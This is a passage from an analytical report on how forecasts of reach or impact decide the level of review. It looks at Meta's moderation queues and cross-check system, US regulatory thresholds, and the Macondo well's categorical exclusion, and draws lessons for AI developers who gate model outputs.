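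Their rule instead sends a post to review if the expected harm from leaving the decision to software is greater than the estimated harm from delaying other posts. It uses the number of similar posts already waiting to estimate that delay, so the bar for review rises as the queue grows. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, including some that adapted to changes in workload. It handles changing review capacity, but it still needs reasonably accurate estimates of harm in absolute terms.

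### Getting more from the same reviewers

Better ranking can reduce harm without better forecasts of reach. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate how likely a post is to break the rules. Meta had many models for this, some learned from data and some written by hand, and their reliability changed as new kinds of violation appeared. The researchers combined them into one score and used a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its own choices, to keep adjusting how much each model counted. This raised Meta's main measure of moderation performance by 13 percent.

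Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, studied when to review a post. They show that ranking by expected future views can waste reviewers' time, because some of the uncertainty about those views disappears if the reviewer waits. In a version of their example, one text post and one video arrive every hour, and there is time for one review an hour. The text gets 2,000 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3,000 views in its first hour, then has an even chance of getting either no more views or 6,000 an hour for the next four hours.

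The video will get 15,000 views on average and the text 10,000, so a ranking by expected views always puts the new video first. Each text then goes unreviewed and gets all its 10,000 views. A better plan is to let the video run for an hour. If it takes off, the reviewer checks it then, and otherwise reviews a text. The new video gets 3,000 views while it waits, and half of the texts go unreviewed, which adds 5,000 views an hour on average. Unreviewed posts then get a total of 8,000 views an hour instead of 10,000.

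For real queues, the researchers suggest adding a post's views in the last period to a forecast of its remaining views, then multiplying the sum by the probability that the post breaks the rules. In the forecast, any outcome above a fixed cap counts only as the cap. Suppose the cap is 50,000. One post has a 1 percent chance of getting 5 million more views and will otherwise get none, so its forecast without the cap is 50,000. Another will certainly get 20,000. The cap lowers the first post's forecast to 500, so the second is reviewed first if both have the same recent views and are equally likely to break the rules. If the first post starts to spread, its score will rise and a reviewer can check it then.

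The researchers simulated this with the real view histories of YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities. Views of violating posts fell by at least 3.6 percent compared with existing rankings. Alternatively, a platform could prevent the same number of violating views with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. These gains come from being able to look at a post again later. A decision that must be made before release doesn't allow this, so it should give full weight to a small probability of an enormous audience.

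Even an excellent ranking can do little to prevent delays when reviewers are almost fully occupied. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas without changing the total reviewer hours available. The share of time that reviewers spent on posts rose from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and the average wait rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). With almost no spare time, reviewers cannot catch up after a busy period before the next one begins.

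### Cross-check: a second look before removal

Cross-check deals with the opposite mistake, removing posts that do not break the rules. Meta suspends a planned removal until someone has reviewed it, and the post usually stays visible in the meantime. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the company started the programme in 2013 and at first selected posts from lists of important accounts.

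After a former employee's disclosures about its cross-check programme in 2021, Meta asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, the programme guarantees extra review for posts from listed accounts, while posts from everyone else can get it through General Secondary Review, which Meta began in 2021 and extended to all users in early 2022.

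A program called the cross-check ranker selects posts for General Secondary Review. It uses five factors:

- how sensitive the topic is, or how much it is trending;
- how severe the planned action is;
- how likely it is that the action would be a mistake;
- how many people the post will probably reach;
- how sensitive the account or page is, which depends largely on Meta's lists.

These factors resemble the terms of the gate rule. The chance of a mistake corresponds to p, predicted reach corresponds to N, and the other three indicate how bad a mistake would be. But the Oversight Board reports that the sensitivity of the topic and of the account count most. Account sensitivity depends partly on how far up the company a complaint would go, so the ranking also reflects harm to Meta. Predicted reach therefore counts for less here than in integrity value, though Meta has not said exactly how much.

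Suppose a user posts a photograph of a breast cancer scar, and software marks it for removal as nudity. Meta first checks for a "technical correction", which exempts a particular account from a particular kind of penalty. If there is none and the account is not on a list, the ranker scores the planned removal. Meta removes the photograph at once if the score is low, and queues it for a regional team or an outside contractor if the score is high.

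The photograph stays up if the reviewer finds that it breaks no rule, and Meta generally removes it if the reviewer agrees with the software. A more specialised team, which can make exceptions for context or public interest, sees such a case only if it has time left over. If nobody reviews the photograph within two to four days, it "times out" and Meta carries out the software's original decision to remove it.

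### Too few reviewers for the posts selected

When Meta briefed the Oversight Board in February 2022, reviewers were overturning about 80 percent of the planned removals in General Secondary Review. Between March and May, they overturned about 70 percent. These figures measure the system's precision, which is high, but they don't test its reach forecast, because a post can be harmless however many people will see it. They also don't show that the second decisions were right, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked their accuracy.

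Cross-check reviews probably caught only a tiny share of Meta's enforcement mistakes. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even if only 1 percent were wrong, that would be a million mistakes a day. Meta puts cross-check reviews at "several thousand" a day. If reviewers handled 5,000 and overturned 80 percent, they would correct 4,000 mistakes, or 0.4 percent of the total. Since so many of the posts they did review involved mistakes, more reviewers would almost certainly have found more.

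Reviewers had to handle posts from listed accounts first. In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, whose posts could go through as many as five reviews before Meta acted. Reviewers spent only the remaining time on General Secondary Review. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably removing many harmless posts because they had timed out before review. The 70 or 80 percent figure may not apply to those posts, because reviewers may have started with the clearest mistakes, but it suggests that many of them were harmless.

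The delays also removed much of the benefit of forecasting views. Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The longest took 222 days. Meta said it had classed the posts that waited longest as less severe. At the typical rate in Haimovich and colleagues' data, a post gets more than 99 percent of its views within five days. A review after that can still lead to a correction or a penalty, but it can hardly change how many people see the post.

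The best-known failure involved the Brazilian footballer Neymar. The Oversight Board cites press reports that he posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent, in clear violation of Meta's rules. The video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

The account had more than 100 million followers, so a forecast based on follower count alone would have put the video near the top of any list, and a better forecast of reach would not have helped. Meta lacked a reviewer who could act on the video at once, or a rule that hid such a video until someone had checked it. The Oversight Board recommended more capacity, and hiding or removing the most serious suspected violations during the extra review.

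### Meta's reply and later changes

Meta defends cross-check by saying that mistakes involving prominent accounts and large groups affect many people. It also says that the extra reviews protect journalists in conflict zones and human rights defenders, whose posts software can easily misjudge. It openly gives business reasons too, such as keeping the trust of major advertisers. The Oversight Board accepted that a system for preventing mistakes could be useful, but found that cross-check served business interests more directly than human rights.

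Of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations, Meta promised to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part. It rejected five and said it would study the feasibility of one. It committed to clearing the backlog for listed accounts and setting time limits for reviews, and said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It also agreed not to shrink the queue artificially by raising the score a post needs to enter it, which would have let more mistaken removals go through without a second review.

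In January 2025 Meta announced that its moderation software would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations. For less severe ones, the company would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. This should mean fewer mistaken removals for cross-check to catch, but it also means many posts cannot enter a review queue until someone has seen and reported them.

Much less is known about what happened to the rankings. Meta's public description of cross-check, last updated in November 2024, still lists predicted reach among the ranker's factors. The November 2026 version of Gocmen and colleagues' paper still includes predicted remaining views among the rankings used in practice. Neither source shows whether Meta has changed the weights or how many reviewers cross-check now has.

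Meta does not appear to have published the accuracy of the reach forecasts in its live systems either. Haimovich and colleagues' figures are for a research model tested on posts from 2020, and the model behind the cross-check ranker may be better or worse. The Oversight Board asked Meta to report how many views rule-breaking posts gathered while they waited for extra review, but Meta refused. Those figures would have shown how much harm the delays allowed, and comparing them with the ranker's predictions would have directly tested its forecasts.

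## US federal rules: impact forecasts that decide the level of scrutiny

US federal agencies forecast a rule's effects before it applies to anyone. This is closer to what a pre-release gate does than Meta's forecasts, which rank posts that are already public. The agency that wants the rule makes the forecast, which helps determine how much analysis and outside review the rule gets. One threshold is an amount of money, and another depends on how many small businesses and other small organisations the rule will significantly affect.

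### The $100 million line

A regulatory impact analysis forecasts a rule's costs and benefits and compares them with those of alternatives. Analysts start from a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. They then estimate how many firms or people the rule will affect, how they will comply, and what compliance will cost each one. If a rule makes 100 factories install filters at $200,000 each, the forecast cost is $20 million. Analysts calculate benefits, such as prevented illnesses, in a similar way.

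President Reagan made these analyses a standing requirement in 1981. Under his order, agencies had to send their rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them (Mendelson and Wiener, *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, 2014). "Major" rules, mainly those with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, needed a full impact analysis.

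*Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (Acs and Cameron, 2013) reports that OIRA reviewed more than 2,000 rules a year until 1993, when President Clinton let it concentrate on the more important ones. This left three tiers. Most rules get no OIRA review, "significant" rules are reviewed, and "economically significant" rules, which reach the $100 million threshold, also need a detailed analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.

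President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million by executive order in April 2023. Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* explains that President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which restored the $100 million threshold. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules from July, still used the lower figure. The threshold is not adjusted for inflation. The $100 million set in 1981 would be more than $300 million in today's money, so the threshold now covers many rules that it would once have left out.

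The threshold is a total dollar amount, regardless of how many people are affected. A rule that costs 5 million people $20 a year each reaches it, as does one that costs 100 companies $1 million each, but a rule that costs 50 million people $1 each does not. In the basic gate rule's terms, the agency has to forecast N × h, the number of people affected times the effect on each, so an error in either can put a rule in the wrong tier.

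OIRA reviewed only 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant, and a review typically takes about two and a half months (Crews, 2026, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*).

### How the forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked only a few of these forecasts against what happened. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found 25 rules with both an official forecast and a reasonably detailed later estimate. Most came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and seven came from California or abroad. The researchers called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within the agency's range or, where the agency gave a single figure, within 25 percent of it.

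| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in pollution or other hazards | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

According to the paper's abstract, forecasts of total cost were too low for six rules, but the number in the results is two, and six is the number for unit costs. In the updated journal version (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for three.

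An agency can forecast a rule's total cost correctly even if it misjudges the number of plants affected and the cost to each. In a hypothetical case from Harrington and colleagues, an agency expects 100 plants to pay $200,000 each, but 200 plants pay $100,000 each. The total is $20 million either way, so the forecast puts the rule in the correct tier even though the agency missed half of the plants.

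Other comparisons have found a more even mix of overestimates and underestimates. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, cites a 2005 review by the White House budget office that covered 40 rules with comparable figures. Cost estimates were too high for 16 rules, too low for 12 and about right for 12, though the review reused some of Harrington's cases. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

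Harrington also compared forecast and actual benefit-cost ratios for 61 rules. Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, summarised the results in a 2013 column in Carrier Management. The forecast was about right for 16 rules, and the actual ratio was better than forecast for 24 and worse for 21. Sunstein concluded that the evidence supports neither business groups, who accuse agencies of understating costs, nor progressive groups, who accuse them of exaggerating costs.

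These ratios show whether rules were worth having, but not whether they were in the right tier. An error in the number affected cancels out of the ratio, but it can put a rule in the wrong tier. Suppose an agency expects a rule to cover 1,000 factories, with benefits of $300 million a year and costs of $150 million. If it covers only 300 factories, the benefits are $90 million and the costs $45 million. The ratio is still 2, but the rule should have been below the threshold.

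### Why the estimates go wrong

Forecasters often fail to predict how people and firms will respond to a new rule. In the early 1970s, US officials estimated that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Harrington and colleagues report that after the limit took effect, farmers found ways to reduce its impact and had to destroy three cattle.

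*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies provided any evidence about a rule's total cost, so the review is better evidence of why forecasts go wrong than of how large the errors are.

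Technology accounts for some of the surprises. To reduce acid rain, a 1990 law made power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. Forecasters expected the filtering equipment to remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but it typically removed about 95 percent. Power stations could also mix far more low-sulphur coal into their fuel than engineers had thought possible.

The baseline can be wrong too. Railway deregulation and other developments would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about two million tons even without the law. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust limit would affect. Its coke oven rule cost much less than expected, mainly because many firms did not fully comply, so workers also got less protection.

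Some errors come from the rulemaking process. Agencies often soften a rule after estimating its cost and do not always update the estimate. They may also forecast the highest plausible cost instead of the average, partly because a cautious estimate is easier to defend in court. Industry is quick to object to estimates that are too low, and has a stronger reason to do so than anyone has to challenge estimates that are too high.

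Public construction projects have the opposite problem. Harrington and colleagues recall that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure between the 1920s and 1960s, routinely understated costs to win approval and raised them once work had begun. They also cite a study of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. The officials and their contractors wanted the projects to go ahead, whereas firms that must pay for a new rule usually oppose it, and their objections help keep the agency from understating its cost.

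### Inaccuracy and bias

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that these studies do not show that agencies systematically overestimate costs, because most forecasts can be too high even if forecasts are right on average. Suppose nine out of ten rules cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a rule is. The correct forecast for each rule is the average cost, $100 million, which will be too high nine times out of ten.

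Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. In Simpson's example, a rule has an equal chance of costing 50 or 150, so the unbiased forecast is 100. That forecast is twice the actual cost if the rule costs 50 and two-thirds of it if the rule costs 150. The average ratio is therefore 1.33, which looks like an overestimate of a third.

He therefore tested for bias with a regression, which estimates how actual costs vary with forecast costs. Only 18 of the cases that earlier researchers had discussed had usable figures for both, and only one of those was an EPA rule. He found no clear sign of bias. But the forecasts ranged from about a fifth to 11 times the actual cost, which he considered the more important result. Their R² was 0.889, far above anything in the Twitter studies, probably because a few very expensive rules dominated the score.

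Forecast errors are more likely to put a rule on the wrong side of the $100 million threshold when its true effect is close to that amount. Suppose forecasts are typically too high or too low by a factor of 2, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A rule with a true effect of $150 million then has a 28 percent chance of being forecast below the threshold and avoiding the full analysis. For a rule with a true effect of $1 billion, the chance is only about 1 in 2,200. Even poor forecasts can therefore put most of the largest cases above a threshold, provided the errors are not much larger for them.

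It is unclear whether this holds for federal rules. Researchers mostly study rules that had a detailed forecast. If an agency forecast an effect of $20 million and the real figure was $500 million, researchers would often have no full analysis to compare with the outcome. The existing studies therefore cannot show the recall of the $100 million threshold, which is the share of truly large rules that it catches.

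The samples are also unrepresentative in other ways. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Forecasts overestimated costs for seven of the eight. Power stations also appear often in this research because they report unusually detailed data.

### Do agencies stay below the line on purpose?

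An agency could avoid the full analysis by forecasting a smaller effect, or by splitting a rule with an effect of $180 million a year into two with effects of $90 million each. Mendelson and Wiener list this first among 12 ways to avoid OIRA. Others include issuing informal guidance instead of a rule, submitting too many rules at once for OIRA to read properly, and making policy through enforcement cases or legal settlements.

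Mendelson and Wiener think that splitting rules and understating their impact are less likely to work than critics assume. OIRA deals with the same agencies year after year, so it can learn to recognise and respond to these tactics. Mendelson and Wiener expect enforcement cases and settlements to escape review more easily, but describe this as conjecture.

Known cases don't show how often agencies avoid OIRA review, because successful attempts may have gone unnoticed. In one known case, in 1993, the Washington Post reported on new labelling requirements for meat and poultry that OIRA had not seen. OIRA's administrator called the agency and insisted that it submit the rule or withdraw it, and the agency submitted it.

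Acs and Cameron looked for signs that agencies were avoiding review, using the number of rules that 25 agencies proposed between 1995 and 2010. If agencies were splitting rules, those under heavier review should have proposed fewer economically significant rules and more small ones. The researchers measured how heavily each agency was reviewed by the share of its more important rules that OIRA examined.

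A simple comparison could mislead, because OIRA may review an agency heavily in response to the rules it proposes. The researchers therefore used the fact that seven of the 25 agencies were independent commissions, whose rules OIRA could not review at the time. They assumed that, after adjusting for factors such as each agency's past output, this exemption affected the number of rules only through OIRA's reviews.

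Heavily reviewed agencies proposed more small rules. The estimated effect on economically significant rules was negative, as expected if agencies were splitting large rules, but its standard error was larger than the estimate. When the researchers instead used the review rate from the previous two-year Congress, both estimates changed sign. They concluded that there was no clear evidence that agencies were avoiding review.

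The study could easily have missed it, though. The average agency proposed about two economically significant rules per Congress and about 50 smaller ones, so even regular splitting would have changed the counts very little. The counts also used the agencies' own labels, so if an agency understated a rule's effect, the rule counted as a small one. A better test would be to collect the forecasts and see whether suspiciously many fall just below $100 million.

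In February 2025, President Trump extended OIRA's reviews to most independent agencies, which made a new comparison possible. But Acs and Cameron took their data from the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government is supposed to publish twice a year. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), neither the autumn 2025 nor the spring 2026 edition had appeared by mid-2026.

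### A "substantial number" of small entities

The small-business threshold leaves agencies more discretion. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires them to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, non-profits and local governments, and to consider less burdensome alternatives. An agency can skip this analysis if its head certifies that the rule will not have a "significant economic impact" on a "substantial number" of these entities. Since 1996, the agency has had to publish a factual basis for the certification.

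The Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial". The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, suggests in its guide for agencies that a cost above 1 percent of revenue could be significant and that a quarter of the small entities in a sector could be a substantial number. The Department of Health and Human Services usually requires a change of more than 3 to 5 percent of revenue. The same forecast, that a rule will cost each of 10,000 small clinics 2 percent of revenue, could therefore count as significant under the guide's test but usually would not under the department's.

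A threshold set as a share can also give a very different result from one set as a count. If the threshold is a quarter of the small firms in a sector, a rule that badly hurts 10 firms would meet it in a sector of 40, but a rule that badly hurts 20,000 would miss it in a sector of 100,000.

Courts have narrowed the count further. In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), small electricity cooperatives challenged a rule that let utilities charge customers for part of the cost of power plants still under construction. The cooperatives bought power from those utilities, but the rule did not regulate them as customers. A federal appeals court held that the agency had to consider only small entities directly subject to the rule.

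Counting only the entities that a rule directly regulates can leave out nearly everyone it affects. In 2022 the Department of Transportation certified a fuel-economy rule for car makers, although its analysis forecast that the average price of a new vehicle would rise by more than $1,000. Several million small entities own or buy vehicles, but under the court's approach they do not count. A developer would do the same by counting only the company that asked an AI system for code and not that company's customers.

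The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 195 significant rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that were subject to the Act. It reported in *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) that agencies had certified 142 of them, or 73 percent, at the proposal stage.

GAO then checked 55 certifications by four agencies and found a factual basis in all of them. It looked more closely at 37 certifications for rules that agencies expected to have some effect on small entities. In 27 of these, the agency did not state what it considered a substantial number, and in 30 it did not examine indirect effects. GAO noted that the Act does not require agencies to consider indirect effects, though the Office of Advocacy recommends it.

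One of its examples shows how outsiders can correct a forecast. The Federal Aviation Administration certified a proposed safety rule for airports but asked small airports what it would cost them. After many commenters described extra burdens, the agency did a full analysis and changed the rule to affect fewer small airports.

### Certified, but worth at least $100 million

The head of the Office of Advocacy, Trump appointee Casey Mulligan, reached a much harsher verdict in January 2026. In *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens* (Mulligan 2026), he examined all 12,025 final rules in his dataset from the Biden administration. He reports that agencies certified 6,217 of them, about half, including 204 of the 419 major rules. Most of those 419 were major because they were expected to have an annual effect of at least $100 million.

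Mulligan used AI to classify what each rule said about small entities and to check whether each certification included both the number of small entities affected and the typical cost to each. Of the 204 certified major rules, 60 lacked at least one of these numbers. Among the other certified rules, excluding some routine aviation ones, more than two-thirds did.

This check can detect missing numbers but not wrong ones. To find wrong numbers, Mulligan relied on 50 examples he selected himself and sorted the problems into five patterns. Agencies ignored direct costs or penalties, treated business closures as insignificant, dismissed paperwork they had counted elsewhere, set thresholds too high, or left out indirect effects they had already estimated.

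Some of these certifications are hard to defend. The Department of Agriculture certified a rule on a food programme for mothers and young children, although it expected at least 1.67 million hours of paperwork. Nearly 90 percent of the affected shops were small, and the department estimated that about 150 small shops might leave the programme.

A rule can be both major and certified without contradiction. If a rule costs 5.9 million small firms a total of $100 million, each pays about $17 on average. A rule can also fall almost entirely on large companies. Mulligan lists one certified rule, on overdrafts at "very large financial institutions", because Congress later struck it down. Few small businesses would have had to comply with it.

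Mulligan estimates, from only nine rules, that wrongly certified rules would have cost small entities $200 billion to $600 billion in present value. Three rules on vehicle emissions account for about $400 billion of the upper figure, through higher prices and the loss of vehicles that small businesses would have preferred. The total therefore depends heavily on the indirect effects that courts let agencies leave out.

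Mulligan disagrees with GAO mostly about what the law requires. GAO's auditors accepted a stated reason as a factual basis, while he wanted two numbers consistent with the rest of the rule. In the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Statement of Actions Taken in Response to GAO Report Number GAO-25-106950* (2025), he had already accused GAO of "whitewashing" violations and of examining too few agencies. GAO had criticised his office too, for never training 87 of the 181 agencies that make rules.

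Mulligan covered only one administration, led by the opposing party, so his figures cannot show whether it wrongly certified more rules than others did. There is some evidence that similar behaviour has occurred since. Goodwin (2025) objected that the Trump administration's EPA had certified a proposal to repeal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles simply by asserting that it would relieve small firms of a burden. Under the Office of Advocacy's own guide, agencies should consider benefits as well as costs, so the EPA should have counted the loss of any benefits from the old standards.

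All 50 of Mulligan's examples are rules that add burdens, and he considers the law less clear about rules that remove them. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, from the White House budget office (OMB), allows agencies to presume either that rules removing burdens do not need the extra analysis required by a separate presidential order on small entities, or that the standard review is enough. Under either party, the people who set the tests for scrutiny have an interest in which rules face it.

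### What AI developers can and cannot copy

A federal agency can spend months on one forecast because it makes few large rules. An AI developer cannot spend that long on each output, but it could on a type of output or a repeated behaviour, such as how a chatbot answers questions about medicine doses. Environmental regulators similarly sort projects by type, an approach that failed badly for the Macondo oil well.

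A rule also specifies who must comply with it, so an agency can often count the factories or hospitals covered. Agencies still get the number wrong. A chatbot's developer usually has no list of the people who will see or rely on an answer.

Agencies publish their larger forecasts, and opponents have the time and motive to find mistakes. An AI developer's reach forecasts will usually be internal, so nobody outside the company could object if a low forecast let a product team skip a review. The developer could have a separate team make the forecasts, and have reviewers check a random sample of outputs whose forecasts fell below the threshold. That sample would also provide an estimate of how many large cases the threshold misses, which the studies of federal rules lack.

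The developer also needs to decide in advance how serious an effect must be to count toward a threshold such as "10,000 people affected", and whether to include people affected only through someone else's product. The small-entity rules show that forecasters who can choose these definitions case by case can often choose the level of scrutiny too.

Small effects can add up even if nobody splits anything on purpose. Mulligan points out that if agencies ignore any rule that costs a firm less than 3 percent of its revenue, 50 rules at 2 percent each could take all of the firm's revenue without a single analysis. Similarly, an AI system that sends 1,000 different messages to 100 people each could reach 100,000 people without triggering a gate set at 10,000. The gate would have to apply to the combined reach of outputs that share a source or a likely fault.

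AI developers should find it much easier than regulators to learn from their forecasting mistakes. Simpson found only 18 usable pairs of forecast and actual costs from decades of regulation in four countries. A company that publishes AI outputs on its own platform could record a forecast for each one and compare it with the number of people who had seen the output after a week. It would soon have thousands of such pairs.

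## The Macondo oil well: a high-impact project placed in a low-impact category

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo exploratory oil well blew out under almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers, and more than 4 million barrels of oil (over 630 million litres) escaped into the sea over the next 87 days. A year earlier, the federal agency in charge had approved BP's drilling plan under the lowest of three tiers of environmental review, without studying what a blowout at this well would do. The agency had chosen that tier based on the type of project and its location.

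### Three tiers of review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, including the permits they give to companies, before they decide. It does not oblige them to choose the least harmful option. The White House office that oversees these reviews sets out the three tiers in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010):

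- An environmental impact statement is for actions that could have significant effects. The agency compares alternatives and publishes a draft for public comment before the final version.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study for cases where the agency is unsure. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write a full statement.
- A categorical exclusion is for types of action that the agency has already found, after public comment, to have no significant effects in normal circumstances, either singly or together. These actions need neither an assessment nor a statement.

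An exclusion is a forecast about a whole category of projects, so agencies need a way to catch exceptions. Before applying an exclusion, officials must check for "extraordinary circumstances". At the Department of the Interior, these included highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, unknown environmental risks, and harm to endangered species. If officials find such a circumstance and cannot avoid it, they must write at least an assessment.

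### From the national programme to the drilling permits

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that then regulated offshore drilling, made five kinds of decision that led to the Macondo well. A later review could rely on an earlier, broader one instead of repeating it.

| Decision | Type of review | Spill size studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National leasing programme, April 2007 | Impact statement | 1,500 barrels from a platform, 4,600 from a pipeline |
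| Eleven Gulf lease sales, April 2007 | Impact statement | 4,600 barrels |
| The sale that included BP's site, October 2007 | Assessment | No new estimate |
| BP's exploration plan, spring 2009 | Exclusion | None |
| Four drilling permits, May 2009 to April 2010 | Exclusion | None |

In its second impact statement, MMS put the chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years at more than 99 percent and expected 11 to 13 of them, according to *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011), a legal analysis for Congress. Alexander found that MMS nevertheless modelled no spill larger than 4,600 barrels, which it considered the most likely size for a spill of more than 1,000 barrels. The Council on Environmental Quality says that MMS drew some conclusions about spills above 10,000 barrels. Neither account suggests that MMS studied a spill of millions of barrels.

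BP's exploration plan, which MMS received in February 2009, gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. At that rate, a blowout would release 4,600 barrels in 41 minutes. One MMS office compared the worst case with BP's claim that it could handle 300,000 barrels a day, but the environmental review did not include the worst-case figure. The environmental reviewers checked for concerns such as shipwrecks and sensitive seabed life, but they did not study spills, because MMS had already done so for the lease sales.

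They also had little time, because the law on offshore drilling gives the agency 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. Official accounts date the two reviews of BP's plan differently, but the last was in April 2009. MMS wrote assessments for Arctic exploration plans under the same law, so the deadline does not fully explain the exclusion. MMS approved the last two drilling permits on the day BP applied for them, the second five days before the explosion.

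Official figures for the spill differ partly because some include oil that was captured before it entered the Gulf. About 4.9 million barrels leaked from the well, and BP and the government captured 0.8 million of them, which left 4.1 million. The figures also differ because officials first estimated the leak at 5,000 barrels a day, then revised this to 62,000 at the start and 53,000 towards the end. Even the lower total of 4.1 million barrels is almost 900 times the largest spill MMS had modelled.

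### How the exclusion came to cover Macondo

The Interior Department established the exclusion in 1981 and revised it in 1986. The exclusion covered exploration and production plans in the central and western Gulf, with exceptions for "relatively untested deep water" and for new or unusual technology. Public comment was a weak safeguard. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for Rulemaking Discontinuing Use of Categorical Exclusions for Approving Exploration Plans* (2023), the department received three comments in 1981, none directly about exclusions, and one in 1986, about historic sites.

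Companies drilled 3,754 wells in more than 1,000 feet of Gulf water between 1974 and 2010, but only about 330 of them by 1986. Drilling at 3,000 to 5,000 feet began in the late 1990s. The exclusion therefore predates any experience with wells at Macondo's depth, and MMS kept using it as drilling moved into deeper water.

Even a long record without a disaster would not have shown that the category was safe. If each deepwater well had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophic blowout, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of drilling 3,753 wells without one. MMS expected one central Gulf lease sale to lead to roughly 400 to 560 wells. At the same risk per well, the chance of at least one disaster among them would be about one in five. An exclusion applies to every well in the category, so the agency has to consider their combined risk, just as a developer has to add up the harm from an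 error that its model repeats to many users.

MMS also left the most relevant disaster, the 1979 blowout of the Mexican well Ixtoc I, out of its statistics. Ixtoc was in the same gulf and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS mentioned it when describing what oil does to turtles and birds, but calculated spill probabilities only from accidents in US waters. Because spill sizes are heavy-tailed, the worst spill can be far larger than the most likely one. MMS expected oil from deepwater spills to break down before reaching land and to have a "minimal" effect, but oil from Macondo fouled more than 1,300 miles of shoreline.

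Each environmental review left the analysis of a large spill to another review. In a 1984 case about drilling off Alaska, a federal appeals court let the government postpone studying a 100,000-barrel spill because the government would know more once companies had surveyed their sites and made plans. At Macondo, MMS had a specific plan to study but relied on the earlier reviews instead. Alexander points out that exclusions are meant for actions that have no significant effects, and that an earlier study of an action's effects does not make it eligible.

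The check for extraordinary circumstances could still have moved the well to a higher tier of review. Harm to endangered species was one of the listed circumstances, and MMS had forecast the deaths of 181 protected sea turtles over 40 years in its assessment of the lease sale. Alexander found that the review documents explicitly addressed only the exceptions for archaeological sites and seabed life. A national commission on the disaster, quoted by the Center for Biological Diversity, found that officials had been "reluctant to conclude that such extraordinary circumstances were present". Like agencies that certify their own rules, these officials would have made more work for themselves by giving a different answer.

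### Would a higher tier have helped?

The exclusion was correct for nearly every well. Of the 3,754 deepwater wells, only Macondo caused a spill on this scale, and assessing all the others would have taken time and money.

The assessments could still have been worth their cost. If a spill like Macondo does $40 billion of damage and happens once per 3,754 wells, the expected damage is about $11 million per well, so a $100,000 assessment pays for itself if it prevents about 1 percent of the expected damage. But a single disaster is a weak basis for estimating a rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 670 to 1 in 150,000, and at the lowest rate the assessment would have to prevent more than a third of the expected damage to pay for itself.

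It is also unclear whether an assessment would have prevented the spill. MMS had already written two full impact statements that covered only much smaller spills, and had found nothing to change when it assessed the lease sale. Another study based on the same statistics would probably have produced the same estimate.

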